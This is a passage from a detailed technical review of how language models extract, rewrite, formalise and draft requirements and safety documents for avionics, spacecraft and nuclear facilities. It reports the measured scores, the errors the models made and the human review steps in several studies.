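- *The blackboard shall support the communication of messages between source and destination processes.*

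Llama, with domain-model information in its prompt, instead required any process that uses such a mechanism to set a buffer's MAX_NB_MESSAGE parameter to "the valid value". This version omits the blackboards and the communication of messages, and it adds a parameter that is not in the original. The prompt may have encouraged the addition, because it told the models to replace general wording with a parameter and its value where possible. Llama's version has a condition and an action and reads like a proper requirement, so a reviewer would need the original sentence to see that it is wrong and incomplete.

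GPT-5.4 did best throughout. Its overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| What the prompt contained | Communication | Health monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Template and instructions only | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Plus passages from ARINC 653, best setting | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Plus the whole domain model | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Plus eight worked examples | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Plus eight examples and passages | 0.80 | 0.69 |
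| Plus eight examples and the domain model | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Neither small model scored above 0.61 in any set-up. Darif and colleagues conclude that eight examples are enough and that a domain model is hardly worth the effort to build and maintain.

The examples came from the same dataset, however. For each requirement, a program picked the most similar of the others and showed the model how the engineers had rewritten them. The gain was much larger for the communication requirements, perhaps because many of them resemble one another. A new project has no such examples until someone writes them, so the scores in the first three rows are a better guide to how well the model would do at the start of one.

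### How to read a score of 0.83

The overall score combines three measures. Splitting precision is the share of the model's sentences that came from a correct split, with the right number of sentences for that original and one subject, verb and object in each. Template accuracy is the share of conditions and actions for which the model chose the right type. Slot precision is the share of blanks filled with the right content. Darif and colleagues gave splitting a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. For GPT-5.4 with eight examples, the communication dataset gives

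0.2 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.83

and the health monitor gives 0.2 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.75.

This does not mean that 83% of the requirements were right, because the later measures count only what passed the earlier ones. Template accuracy ignores requirements that the model split wrongly, and slot precision ignores blanks in the wrong type of template. Multiplying the three shares gives a rough estimate of how much got through all three stages. For the communication dataset, splitting recall, the share of the engineers' requirements that the model split off correctly, was 0.83, so the product is 0.83 × 0.89 × 0.78, or about 0.58. For the health monitor it is about 0.36. Even these figures describe blanks rather than whole requirements. A simple action has three blanks, and one wrong blank can spoil the requirement.

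The scoring was also too harsh in places. A script compared the filled-in blanks with the engineers' wording and marked "error" as wrong where they had written "detected error". GPT-5.4 often wrote in the passive despite the instructions, and it lost points for this even where the meaning was right.

In other places the scoring was too lenient. The script checked only the mandatory blanks, so a model could drop a detail such as "within the partition" without losing points. For a condition on a value, the script checked the parameter's name and the value but apparently not the comparison between them, so a model could change "superior to 0" to "inferior to 0" and still get full marks.

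The overall score also leaves out splitting recall. For the health monitor, recall was 0.64 with eight examples, so about 19 of the 53 expected requirements were missing or not properly separated. With the whole domain model and no examples, recall was 0.85 and that number fell to about 8, yet the overall scores were almost equal (0.75 and 0.74). Darif and colleagues attribute the low recall to compound requirements that GPT-5.4 did not split. The content may therefore still be there, but a test could cover only half of such a requirement.

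No engineer accepted or rejected the models' rewrites in this study, so its scores don't measure how long the review that DO-178C normally requires would take. The models gave a reason and a confidence rating for each rewrite, which could help a reviewer, but Darif and colleagues have not yet analysed the reasons or ratings.

### The DLR pipeline

Darif and colleagues gave the models one requirement at a time, but in a spacecraft project someone first has to extract the requirements from long PDF documents and then check that the documents agree. Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) first tried to have a model do both, as they describe in *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*. The documents were too long for the prompt, and the model made up more information as the prompts grew. RAG didn't solve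 the problem because it missed related passages in other documents.

In the final version, a model gets only a short sample of each document and writes search patterns, such as one that matches the requirement numbers. An ordinary program uses these patterns to extract all the requirements into a database. It also looks for duplicate numbers and checks whether each subsystem requirement cites a system requirement that exists. Language models then judge the wording of individual requirements, flag those that are ambiguous or that no test could clearly show to be met or unmet, and suggest a minimal rewrite.

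People step in at two points. Analysts check the first extracted requirements and correct the patterns. Later, reviewers accept, revise or dismiss each finding. They can also edit a requirement, repair a link or merge duplicates. The tool records each decision with its reason and rebuilds the trace links after an accepted edit.

Real documents are mostly confidential or under export control, so Ben Slimene and colleagues made up a mission with 225 requirements in six documents. The program extracted 218 correctly. It found all four duplicate numbers, six requirements that cited no parent and three that cited a parent that did not exist. The seven it failed to extract may be missing from its findings.

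Five models from 2024 and 2025 checked requirements for ambiguous wording. DeepSeek v3.1 missed about 15 ambiguous requirements and raised 31 false alarms, while Llama 3.3 70B missed about 60 and raised 5. A reviewer using DeepSeek would therefore dismiss 26 more false alarms than one using Llama, but would see about 45 more real problems. Ben Slimene and colleagues recommend a model like DeepSeek for early drafts and one that raises fewer false alarms once the documents are stable. All the models did better on the power and electrical documents, which are full of units and limits, than on the thermal and system-level ones.

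One human expert and GPT-5 created the answer key by labelling the requirements separately and then resolving their disagreements. Both followed the written rules that the tested models had in their prompts, so the scores partly reflect how well a model follows those rules. Ben Slimene and colleagues did not measure how many findings reviewers accepted, revised or dismissed, or how long the reviews took.

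### What a computer can check

The DLR tool compares requirement numbers and measures how similar the wording is, but it can't prove that two requirements contradict each other. To prove a contradiction, engineers translate the requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In its most common form, linear temporal logic, G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until".

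NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) produces such formulas from its own template. A sentence in FRET has up to seven fields, which *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists as scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. For the incubator alarm, the scope is normal mode, the condition is air above the Upper Alarm Temperature, the component is the monitor, the timing is within 5 seconds and the response is that the alarm is on. FRET turns the fields into a formula by fixed rules, and engineers can then simulate the requirement or test a whole set of requirements together.

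Suppose a model proposes two requirements for the incubator's heater:

- *If the air is too hot, the thermostat shall turn the heater off*, or G(hot → not heater).
- *In start-up mode, the thermostat shall keep the heater on*, or G(startup → heater).

Each candidate requirement looks fine by itself, and the two are consistent in the weak sense that both hold in an incubator that always starts cold. A realisability check is stricter and tests whether the thermostat could obey both requirements whatever the surroundings do. The thermostat could not, because a nurse might switch a hot incubator off and on again. The engineer learns of the conflict before reading either candidate in detail, which matters more in a large set. The 146 ARINC requirements form 10,585 pairs, too many to compare by eye.

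*A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a logic solver. SAT-LLM found 83% of the conflicts between requirements with no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone.

These checks apply to the formula, so someone has to make sure the formula matches the sentence. In NASA's workflow, people still do much of the translation by hand. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that engineers must rewrite the prose in FRET's language, match its terms to variables in the design, and find workarounds for whatever the language can't express.

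Language models can take over part of this. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements, five times each. GPT-5.2 did best on a single attempt, with 83% of its formulas correct, and this time the figure does mean the share that was right. One requirement defeated most of the models. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of all attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula was:

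G((automatic mode and no exception) → X override permitted)

When an exception applies, the "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true. A system that permits the override at a forbidden moment would therefore satisfy the formula. An automatic check would not catch this error, and Newcomb and Ochoa note that the formula also looks reasonable to a reader.

Errors become rarer if the model fills in a template and fixed rules produce the formula. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, did this with 79 requirements for satellite control software. One of them tells the navigation computer to switch to its star tracker at once if the BeiDou satellite signal has been missing for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode. With the names that the software uses, the result was:

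G((subMode = INM and flagBD = FALSE and deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)

An older tool left out the 12.8-second timing and required only that the switch happen "eventually", which could be hours later. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the full method produced correct formulas 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the templates and 35% when the model translated directly. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) also reports better translations when models first write the requirements in FRET's language.

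Engineers who don't read temporal logic still need a way to check the formulas a language model writes. In *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, Meng, Lorch and colleagues (2025) at GE Aerospace have a program turn each formula back into stiff English using fixed rules, because a language model might change the meaning. They tested the translation from requirements to formulas on 19 landing-gear requirements with a 2024 version of Mistral 7B. Nine formulas were perfect, eight had a single mistake and two were wrong. All ten failures involved lengths of time. In one, a door had to stay closed for more than 7 seconds, which takes eight one-second steps in the formula, but the model left out the seventh.

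A correct formula can still state the wrong requirement. The incubator alarm that someone mistakenly tied to the comfort band would pass every check described here. A search for contradictions can't reveal an omission, because deleting a requirement never creates a contradiction. Some tools also look for gaps, situations where no requirement determines the output. They could find the heater's missing rule for temperatures between the two limits, but not the missing alarm for power failure if the formulas leave out the power supply. FRET lets engineers arrange requirements as parents and children, but it does not check that the children together satisfy the parent. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) calls knowing which properties to specify one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

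In the drone project, Zrelli and colleagues wrote a formal test for cases in which the software detects a threat but does not manoeuvre to avoid it, and the checker found one. One requirement did not state when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not say how to prioritise several threats. They corrected both and added two more detailed requirements. The checker then found no further cases, though it searched only up to a fixed limit on the number of objects in the model. The independent reviewer then read the requirements and still recorded defects in accuracy and consistency, as well as a requirement that nobody could verify.

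## A nuclear fuel plant: engineers accept or reject each proposal

The independent reviewer in the drone project had 16 requirements to read. A large nuclear project can have thousands, and someone first has to find many of them in regulations, guides and old design reports. Assystem, a French engineering company, built a tool in which a language model finds the requirements and suggests better wording, and an engineer accepts or rejects each proposal. Bourdon, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects with Generative AI*, tried it on a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium and plutonium. They all work for Assystem, so the company was evaluating its own tool.

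The model, CurieLM, is a version of Mistral 7B that Assystem trained further on nuclear texts and instructions. Mistral 7B was one of the two small models that did poorly at rewriting ARINC 653. In *CurieLM* (2024), Assystem's engineers reported a 13% improvement over untuned models.

### A specification written by a model

The trial could use only public documents, mainly a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and descriptions of a mixed-oxide plant in the United States. None of them was a specification in the form the tool needed, so a language model wrote one. It turned the design chapter of the IAEA guide into a report, wrote a second document from that report and a description of a similar plant, and then merged the two chapter by chapter into a 16-page specification.

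This weakens the later checks. An engineer can confirm that a candidate requirement matches the specification, but the specification may itself differ from the IAEA guide. Bourdon and colleagues call the specification "validated" without explaining who validated it or how.

### One candidate on the screen

A program cut the specification into chunks. CurieLM identified the chunks that contained requirements and sorted them into functional requirements (what the plant must be able to do) and non-functional ones (how safely, reliably or well it must do it).

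One item it extracted concerns containers of nuclear material. Where a mix-up could be dangerous, the containers must have features that make their contents easy to identify, such as unique colours, shapes and valves. Bourdon and colleagues show only the extraction step for this item, but they describe the later steps well enough to apply them to it.

The first problem is that the item contains about six requirements. It goes on to cover the inspection of containers, deliveries of plutonium oxide from another American facility, the quality of that oxide, its secure transport, and storage at both sites. The first two requirements read like general safety guidance and the others like arrangements for a particular plant, so the merging step probably combined them. A trace link from this item would have to lead to two documents of very different authority.

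The engineer accepts or rejects each item on the list as a requirement. The interface can break the list down by paragraph or by sentence. Shorter pieces would separate the six container requirements, but they can lose their context. An item on another list from the trial requires "the program" to have provisions for record keeping, without showing which program. Bourdon and colleagues conclude that it should have been removed because nobody could test it. That is reasonable for the sentence as written, but a fuel plant probably does need to keep records. If no other item covers them, rejecting this badly worded one leaves record keeping out of the requirements.

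For each accepted item, the engineer chooses which of INCOSE's writing rules to apply. CurieLM reports whether the item meets each rule and proposes a new wording, and the engineer chooses either the new wording or the original.

The container sentence has two obvious faults. It doesn't name who must provide the identification, and "such as" leaves the list open. To correct the first, CurieLM would have to name the plant, the supplier of the containers or the staff who fill them, and nothing in the sentence indicates which is right.

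### The rules that CurieLM applied badly

The tool began with twenty INCOSE rules. Some of them led CurieLM to add so much interpretation that the engineers counted the results as hallucinations, so they stopped using those rules. Bourdon and colleagues name eight of these rules but do not describe any individual failure, so the last column here gives only a likely explanation for each.

| Rule | What it asks for | What the model may have to add |
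|---|---|---|
| R2 | Active voice, with the responsible party as subject | Who is responsible |
| R6 | A unit for every number | A unit that the source leaves out |
| R10 | No open-ended wording such as "etc." | The rest of the list |
| R23 | No secondary text in brackets | Whether the bracketed text is binding |
| R24 | The members of a group instead of its name | The members |
| R27 | A meaning that does not depend on the heading | Context from the heading |
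| R30 | An explicit condition for each single action | Which condition belongs to which action |
| R34 | "Each" instead of "all", "any" or "both" | Usually nothing |

Most of these rules can't be met by rearranging the existing words. But that explanation is incomplete, because R34 is nearly mechanical, and two of the rules that stayed in use, one banning vague terms such as "approximately" and one requiring explicit timing, can also force a model to invent a number.

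Dropping the rules was sensible, but it means CurieLM would no longer check for the two faults in the container sentence, which fall under R2 and R10. The engineer would have to notice them without its help.

Larger and newer models are not dependable at this kind of checking either. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten models, five generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, judge requirements against INCOSE's quality criteria in a hundred independent runs. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems that experts had identified and raised false alarms in 11% of cases. The models almost always failed to notice when a requirement was unnecessary or incorrect, and newer models were not reliably better than older ones. The test material was small (one of the two sets had 13 requirements, from a NASA robotics challenge), but it came from engineered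 hardware rather than software.

### Finding a place in the plant

In the last step, CurieLM allocates each approved requirement to parts of the plant. It works down the product breakdown structure, a tree of systems and subsystems. It takes one requirement and one group of systems at a time, marks the systems affected and gives a reason. If a marked system has subsystems, it does the same for them, down to the lowest level. The container requirement might go first to a storage system and then to the equipment inside it.

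The engineer gets a table with requirements as rows and parts of the plant as columns, corrects it and exports it to a modelling tool. Here a missing link at least shows up as an empty cell. But if CurieLM fails to mark a top-level system, it doesn't check the subsystems below, and the cells for that whole branch stay empty.

Bourdon and colleagues got the best results with the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, close to zero. The answers then changed less from one call to the next, which made them quicker to check, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Shefa and colleagues tried five temperatures and found that the pattern of errors shifted only modestly.

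### 32 hours against five and a half

To measure the time saved, Assystem asked one systems engineer to do the same work by hand, starting from the 16-page specification and the tree of plant systems. The engineer extracted and classified the requirements, removed duplicates, rewrote the rest to follow six INCOSE rules and allocated them to parts of the plant.

| Step | By hand | With CurieLM | Time saved |
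|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 8.5 hours | 1 hour | 88% |
| Rewording | 16 hours | 2 hours | 87% |
| Allocation | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 66% |

The published total for the work by hand is 31.5 hours, although the three steps add up to 32. With the tool, the total is 5.5 hours, which is nearly six times as fast. Later in the paper, Bourdon and colleagues put the gain at only "2 or 3 times" and add that CurieLM brought no gain on some tasks because the engineer had to rework its results.

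These figures come from a single comparison on one short document, with one engineer whose experience is not given. Bourdon and colleagues do not report who carried out the assisted run, whether that person had already seen the specification, or how much of the assisted time was review. They describe accepting and rejecting items as part of the rewording step, along with checking the rules and choosing the wording. If all of that work on the 94 items CurieLM extracted fitted into the two hours, the engineer had about 77 seconds per item. That is enough to judge whether a sentence makes sense but hardly enough to look up its source, especially if the item has six topics. If some of the review took place outside the two hours, the saving was smaller than 87%.

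The abstract also reports a gain in quality, based on feedback from requirements engineers, but the discussion of the results describes CurieLM's output as generally less precise and lower in quality than the engineer's. The second statement is more believable because it comes with examples and is against the company's interest.

### Requirements that never reach the screen

Line-by-line selection caught plenty of wrong items in this trial.

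| | Extraction tool | CurieLM |
|---|---|---|
| Items extracted | 159 | 94 |
| Rejected | 86 | 38 |
| Accepted | 73 | 56 |
| Reworked | 31 | 26 |

The engineers rejected 40% of CurieLM's items. An unread list would have put all 38 of them into the plant's requirements.

In the paper, the first column is headed "Conventional", which in the table of hours means the engineer working by hand. But this table most likely compares CurieLM with another program, because the text attributes the 159 items to an unnamed "extraction tool", and an engineer would be unlikely to pick out 159 requirements and then reject more than half. The tool could be DeepREXT, which Assystem sells.

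Either way, the engineers accepted 17 more requirements from the other list than from CurieLM's. CurieLM may have missed some, but the difference could also come from how requirements were counted, because CurieLM's items were longer. If four of its 56 accepted items contained as many requirements as the container one, splitting each into six would add 20 and more than close the gap. Only matching the two lists item by item could settle this, and Bourdon and colleagues did not do so. They say that the extraction tool found "most of the major requirements", without giving a number, and make no similar estimate for CurieLM.

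The CurieLM researchers could have checked for omissions. The engineer who spent 8.5 hours on the specification must have produced a list without CurieLM's help, and any requirement found only on that list would be an omission by CurieLM, or at least a disagreement worth looking into. Ben Slimene and colleagues could count the seven requirements their program failed to extract because they had invented the documents and knew the total. Gräßler and Pfeifer (2026), in *Performance evaluation of large language models in extracting requirements sets*, find the same gap across the field, where evaluations mainly assess single requirements and largely neglect the quality of the whole set.

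Starting from CurieLM's list saves an engineer time by removing most of the reading, but it also makes omissions harder to notice. An engineer who reads 16 pages in 8.5 hours spends about half an hour on each page, and is likely to notice when a list leaves something out. The interface shows the items that CurieLM extracted, so when the model wrongly classifies a chunk as containing no requirement, the engineer has nothing to accept or reject.

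CurieLM sorts every chunk of the document, so the program could also display the chunks it set aside, and the engineer could skim them for missed requirements. This would take little time for 16 pages. It would take much longer for thousands of pages, so a project might check only the chapters where an omission would be most dangerous.

Some tools learn from the engineer's decisions. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model proposes requirements based on a program's source code, and every accepted or rejected proposal is added to the prompt as an example. This adapts the model to the reviewer's standards and stops it from repeating proposals. The feedback probably reduces wrong proposals, but it does much less to prevent omissions, because the engineer can't accept or reject a requirement that the model never proposes.

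### Comparable projects since then

Assystem has continued in this direction but has published few results. In *Driving Nuclear Innovation with AI*, Martinez (2025) announced a demonstration with the software company Dassault Systèmes, in which DeepREXT checks the design of a gas-cooled reactor against its requirements and engineers validate the outcome. Martinez promises much less manual effort but gives no measurements. Assystem advertises on its *DeepREXT* page that the tool needs "almost no human intervention" to extract and classify requirements. Bourdon and colleagues concluded that people must verify, and often rework, CurieLM's results before a project can use them.

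The Finnish energy company Fortum did measure what its tool missed. Aho (2025), in *Utilizing Large Language Models to Improve Requirements Tracing*, built a prototype that proposes trace links, a task close to Assystem's allocation step. The project data was confidential and had to stay on local computers, so Aho used two versions of RoBERTa, a language model that compares texts but doesn't write them. The larger had 355 million parameters, about a twentieth of CurieLM's size. Aho trained both versions on links that engineers had made by hand in earlier projects, and mainly measured recall.

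For each requirement, the prototype ranked the possible links by similarity. When it linked requirements to other requirements, its top five suggestions contained about 80% of the true links in three of four test sets. It did worse in the fourth, which linked technical requirements to those in the Finnish regulator's YVL guides, where the level of technical detail is different. When it linked requirements to sections of other documents, the top five contained only about half of the true links. An engineer who only accepted or rejected these suggestions would therefore miss about a fifth of the links in the three better sets and about half of the links to document sections. Showing more suggestions would include more of the true links, and listing every possible link would include them all, but then the engineer would be doing the whole job by hand.

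At Idaho National Laboratory, a subject-matter expert reviewed a language model's output on five tasks related to raising the power of existing reactors. The expert found that the model could supply the technical information for an application "in certain instances" (*AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, 2025). Fayyaz, Elouataoui and colleagues reviewed the wider field in *Natural Language Processing in the Nuclear Industry* (2026) and called for more testing in real conditions.

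The evidence may be thin partly because little of the published work comes from utilities, which have real specifications and engineers to review them. In *Trends in Nuclear Instrumentation and Control Systems 2025*, Ohlson and Olandersson (2025), two engineers from Swedish nuclear plants, report that AI was by far the dominant theme at a large American nuclear conference, but that most of the talks came from laboratories and research institutes and fewer than before from utilities and suppliers. One of the largest utilities, the French company EDF (2026), signed a five-year agreement in May with Mistral, the maker of CurieLM's base model, to develop AI tools for its engineering, maintenance and reactor construction. The plans exclude the systems that control the reactors.

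## A test microreactor: experts correct a drafted safety document

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a language model wrote a whole chapter and nuclear safety analysts then commented on it. At the fuel plant, engineers had instead accepted or rejected single sentences.

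The chapter was for the safety analysis of DOME, a facility the laboratory is building inside the containment of an old experimental reactor. DOME will host experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. For the trial, the team assumed it would host a generic gas-cooled reactor, which exists only as a design study.

### What a safety analysis commits a facility to

DOME needs approval from the US Department of Energy, which requires a preliminary documented safety analysis. This document describes the facility's design and safety systems, the possible hazards and accidents, and the plan for managing safety. A fuller analysis follows before the operators take over the finished building.

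The accident analysis depends on numbers that the designers must then meet. For example, the amount of radioactive gas that reaches people outside in an accident depends partly on how fast the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, leaks. The analysis therefore assumes a maximum leak rate, which becomes a safety requirement for every door seal, valve and cable opening in the wall. Engineers test this by closing the building, pumping in air to a set pressure and measuring how much escapes. Anyone who later wants a looser limit has to redo the analysis first.

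DOME's design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 psig (10 pounds per square inch above the surrounding air pressure).

### 5,500 or 10,500

The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the government cloud service that hosted the tool offered nothing newer than the GPT-4 series. The tool splits the project's documents into passages for RAG and uses several copies of the model to research, write and review the text. The documents included DOME's system descriptions, its hazard evaluation and the design descriptions of the generic reactor.

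In the draft, the containment was to provide "leak-tight performance", with a limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, also at 10 psig. That is nearly double the real limit, and no source document contains the figure.

The wrong number is easy to miss because the unit and the test pressure match the source, 10,500 is a believable size for a leak, and few engineers would know one particular building's leak limit by heart. The figure fails only on correctness. It meets most of the criteria that the incubator's "high temperature" alarm failed, since it has one meaning and a clear pass mark.

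A finished containment that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would fail the limit in the design document but pass the one in the draft. If nobody noticed the error, the test record would show a pass even though the accident analysis assumed a lower leak rate.

To find the error, someone has to locate the source of the number and compare the digits, the unit and the test pressure. The tool made this harder by naming some documents in the text without giving a full reference list. An ordinary program could do part of this check by extracting every number from the draft and searching for it in the cited passage. It would not find 10,500 there, and an engineer could then investigate why.

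### One section, three models

The team found the wrong figure when it compared three drafts of the section on the facility's major structures. Microsoft's tool, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) each wrote one draft from the same prompt. The team scored the drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). All three models are older than the best on sale in December 2026.

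| Measure | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak limit. Claude also cited a document and section number for each technical statement, which makes checking much quicker. GPT-5.2 listed its sources only at the end.

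The scores are a rough guide at best. They cover one section, and Sinha Roy and colleagues do not report how many people scored the drafts or whether they knew which model wrote each one. Some marks are also hard to justify. GPT-5.2 scored 3 for technical semantics even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Microsoft's tool described that system in general terms and scored 2.

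Claude's description of the protection system, which received the perfect score, mentions "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down when two of four independent channels detect a problem. But it lists only three channels, A, B and C. There may be a fourth elsewhere, or the source documents may be inconsistent, so a reviewer should check this before accepting the passage.

Microsoft's tool and the chatbots also differed in more than their models. The tool retrieved passages from its own document library, while the chatbots worked without that retrieval system. GPT-4o may have misread the passage with the leak limit, or the retrieval system may never have supplied it. Sinha Roy and colleagues mainly blame the older model, which is plausible, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

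### What the retrieval settings changed

The team also had Microsoft's tool rewrite the section with different retrieval settings, changing one at a time. Lengths are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

| Setting | Starting value | Effect of lower values | Effect of higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage length | 1,200 tokens | At 600, the most technical detail; at 300, mostly the reactor building | At 2,400, almost the same text twice |
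| Overlap between passages | 180 tokens | At 0, later structures missing | At 360, the opening repeated near the end |
| Neighbouring passages added | 1 | At 0, generic descriptions | At 2, smoother text with placeholders |
| Maximum passages per document | 4 | At 1, generic descriptions | At 8, more subsystems, but "[Facility Name]" left unfilled |
| Minimum relevance | 80% | At 20%, equipment with no clear source | At 100%, wind and snow loads missing |

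The relevance threshold is the setting that matters most for safety. When it was low, the tool admitted loosely related passages, and the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres that many nuclear sites have but that the team could not clearly trace to DOME's documents. When it was high, the draft left out real design values. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the risk of wrong items but increases the risk of omissions.

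The evidence for any particular value is weak because the team generally produced one text per setting, although the same prompt can give different text each time. It compared three texts only for the neighbouring passages. The team judged coverage and style but did not count wrong figures, so nobody knows whether a different setting would have given 5,500.

Sinha Roy and colleagues count placeholders such as "[DETAIL: Dimensions to be confirmed from ECAR-7264]" as a loss of quality. That would be true in a finished document, but in a draft a placeholder is much safer than an invented dimension, because the reviewer can see what is missing and where to look for it.

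### What the analysts found

The safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter, which gave a general description of the plant and an overview of its safety case. They found safety systems that water-cooled reactors have but the generic gas-cooled reactor does not rely on, including emergency core cooling and boric acid to control the reaction. The draft also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts of heat, thirty times the most that DOME can host. One analyst suspected that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors.

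Experienced readers can spot such errors without opening a source document because the errors contradict what they know about microreactors. The leak rate does not contradict that knowledge, and none of the published comments mention it.

The draft also omitted a lot. One analyst wrote that it "lacks quantitative nuclear design parameters". Some of these, such as the shutdown margin (how firmly the control rods can stop the reaction), were missing from the source documents because they had not been set for the hypothetical design. Others were in tables and diagrams, which the retrieval software from 2022 could not process. The draft does not show which parameters the designers still need to decide and which can be looked up in the source documents.

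The chapter also had obvious faults, including leftover prompt instructions, first-person comments and fragments of conversation between the copies of the model, which a limit on their exchanges had cut off. Overview sections were too detailed, and sections repeated information from one another. The tool's function for checking a whole document was not working at the time. Some of the misplaced detail probably arose because the prompt writers were not nuclear safety specialists and had not consulted the analysts about the prompts.

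### Where the 50% comes from

Despite these faults, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. They based this on experience, and nobody timed an analyst writing the chapter or correcting the draft, although Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "demonstrated" elsewhere in the report. Correcting the draft could take much longer if the analyst looks up every figure than if they only improve the text.

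Before the trial, in a plan first issued in September 2025, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) expected digital tools to cut writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50%. The plan included a good test of this estimate, in which independent analysts would compare the draft with DOME's approved safety analysis and score it on a checklist that included time to completion. Department of Energy staff would then conduct a mock review.

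The published trial used a new document format that differed too much from the approved analysis for a section-by-section comparison, and it reports neither timings nor a mock review. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless cited "as much as 50 percent" as the potential saving highlighted by a recent study. The saving may be real, but so far the figure is an informed guess about one chapter.

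### Tests on power-uprate documents

Another group at the laboratory had already found similar errors in documents for power uprates, in which a commercial plant asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to run its reactor at higher power. The application often exceeds 100 pages and must show that the affected systems will stay within their limits. The evidence is spread over roughly 10,000 pages of plant documents.

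*AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* gives a small example from the Farley plant in Alabama, whose containment has a design pressure of 54 psig. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, a 2024 model used with RAG, gave 55. The program had retrieved the wrong source, a standard document for reactors of that type that prints 55 in square brackets, probably for each plant to replace with its own value. In another test, the model gave the right pressure but cited a table that does not contain it.

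Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, then drafted parts of Farley's application. They gave AiVA, the laboratory's GPT-4o-based assistant, the control rod drive sections of other plants' applications as examples. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable. But the draft stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowable limits, although nobody had calculated those loads. It also listed a coolant temperature of 554.2 °F, while Farley's own application has 541.1 °F.

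The examples probably caused both errors. Real applications contain many statements that engineers have reviewed particular loads, and the model reproduced such statements even though no one had done the reviews. An invented review is worse than a wrong temperature, which someone can correct from a document, because only a real calculation can fill the gap it leaves in the safety case.

RAG did not help here. With passages from Farley's documents in the prompt, AiVA's output gave 553.8 °F, named the wrong edition of the engineering code and again referred to a review that had not taken place. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 that the laboratory had trained further on NRC documents essentially copied another plant's section.

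For the full application, Mapes and colleagues had models write all 82 required sections and measured how similar the text was to Farley's real application. Examples from earlier applications raised AiVA's average score from 0.264 to 0.392, while RAG made no significant difference for any model. The score is a weak test of whether RAG supplied the right facts, because other plants' real applications also scored well against Farley's even though their figures are for different reactors. Mapes and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is poor at detecting differences such as a plant-specific number, which an expert still needs to check.

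In February 2025 the researchers also asked what were then OpenAI's most advanced models for the containment design pressure at six plants or units. The o3-mini-high model got all six right with its "deep research" function, which searches documents for several minutes. Without that function it got two right, as did o1-pro. But even the deep research version failed when they added "in psig" to the question about one plant. A drafter who asked only once would not have seen this inconsistency.

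### Settling the evidence before the model writes

In *From Data to Evidence* (2026), Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear proposed limiting what a language model can contribute by having a program assemble the evidence and the model turn it into prose. They tried this design on the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University, with a language model they do not name.

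It works as follows:

1. The program splits the documents into passages at their headings. Each passage carries a record of its document, page and section, and this record stays with it through to the draft.
2. A template for each section lists the topics that the regulator's guidance requires. It also lists systems that the reactor doesn't have, for which the program inserts a fixed "not applicable" statement without using the model.
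3. The program retrieves passages, giving priority to the current version of each document, and warns the analyst if a required topic has no evidence.
4. The model writes the section from these passages alone. Its instructions are to cite one for every factual claim and to insert a marker wherever information is missing.
5. The program compares each sentence with the passages and flags any that resemble none of them. A second model can then judge the flagged sentences.
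6. Once all the sections exist, the program searches them for quantities that have different values in different places.

Several of these steps address faults in the DOME chapter. A "not applicable" entry would have kept out the emergency cooling system, and a marker would have shown that the shutdown margin was missing. However, the program doesn't look for topics that the template lacks.

In the pilot, the model drafted 47 of the report's 53 sections in about 90 minutes. It left 201 markers in 28 of those sections, and the team used the markers as a list of documents to find. A search for conflicting values found three, including a rated power in one chapter that came from a superseded design limit.

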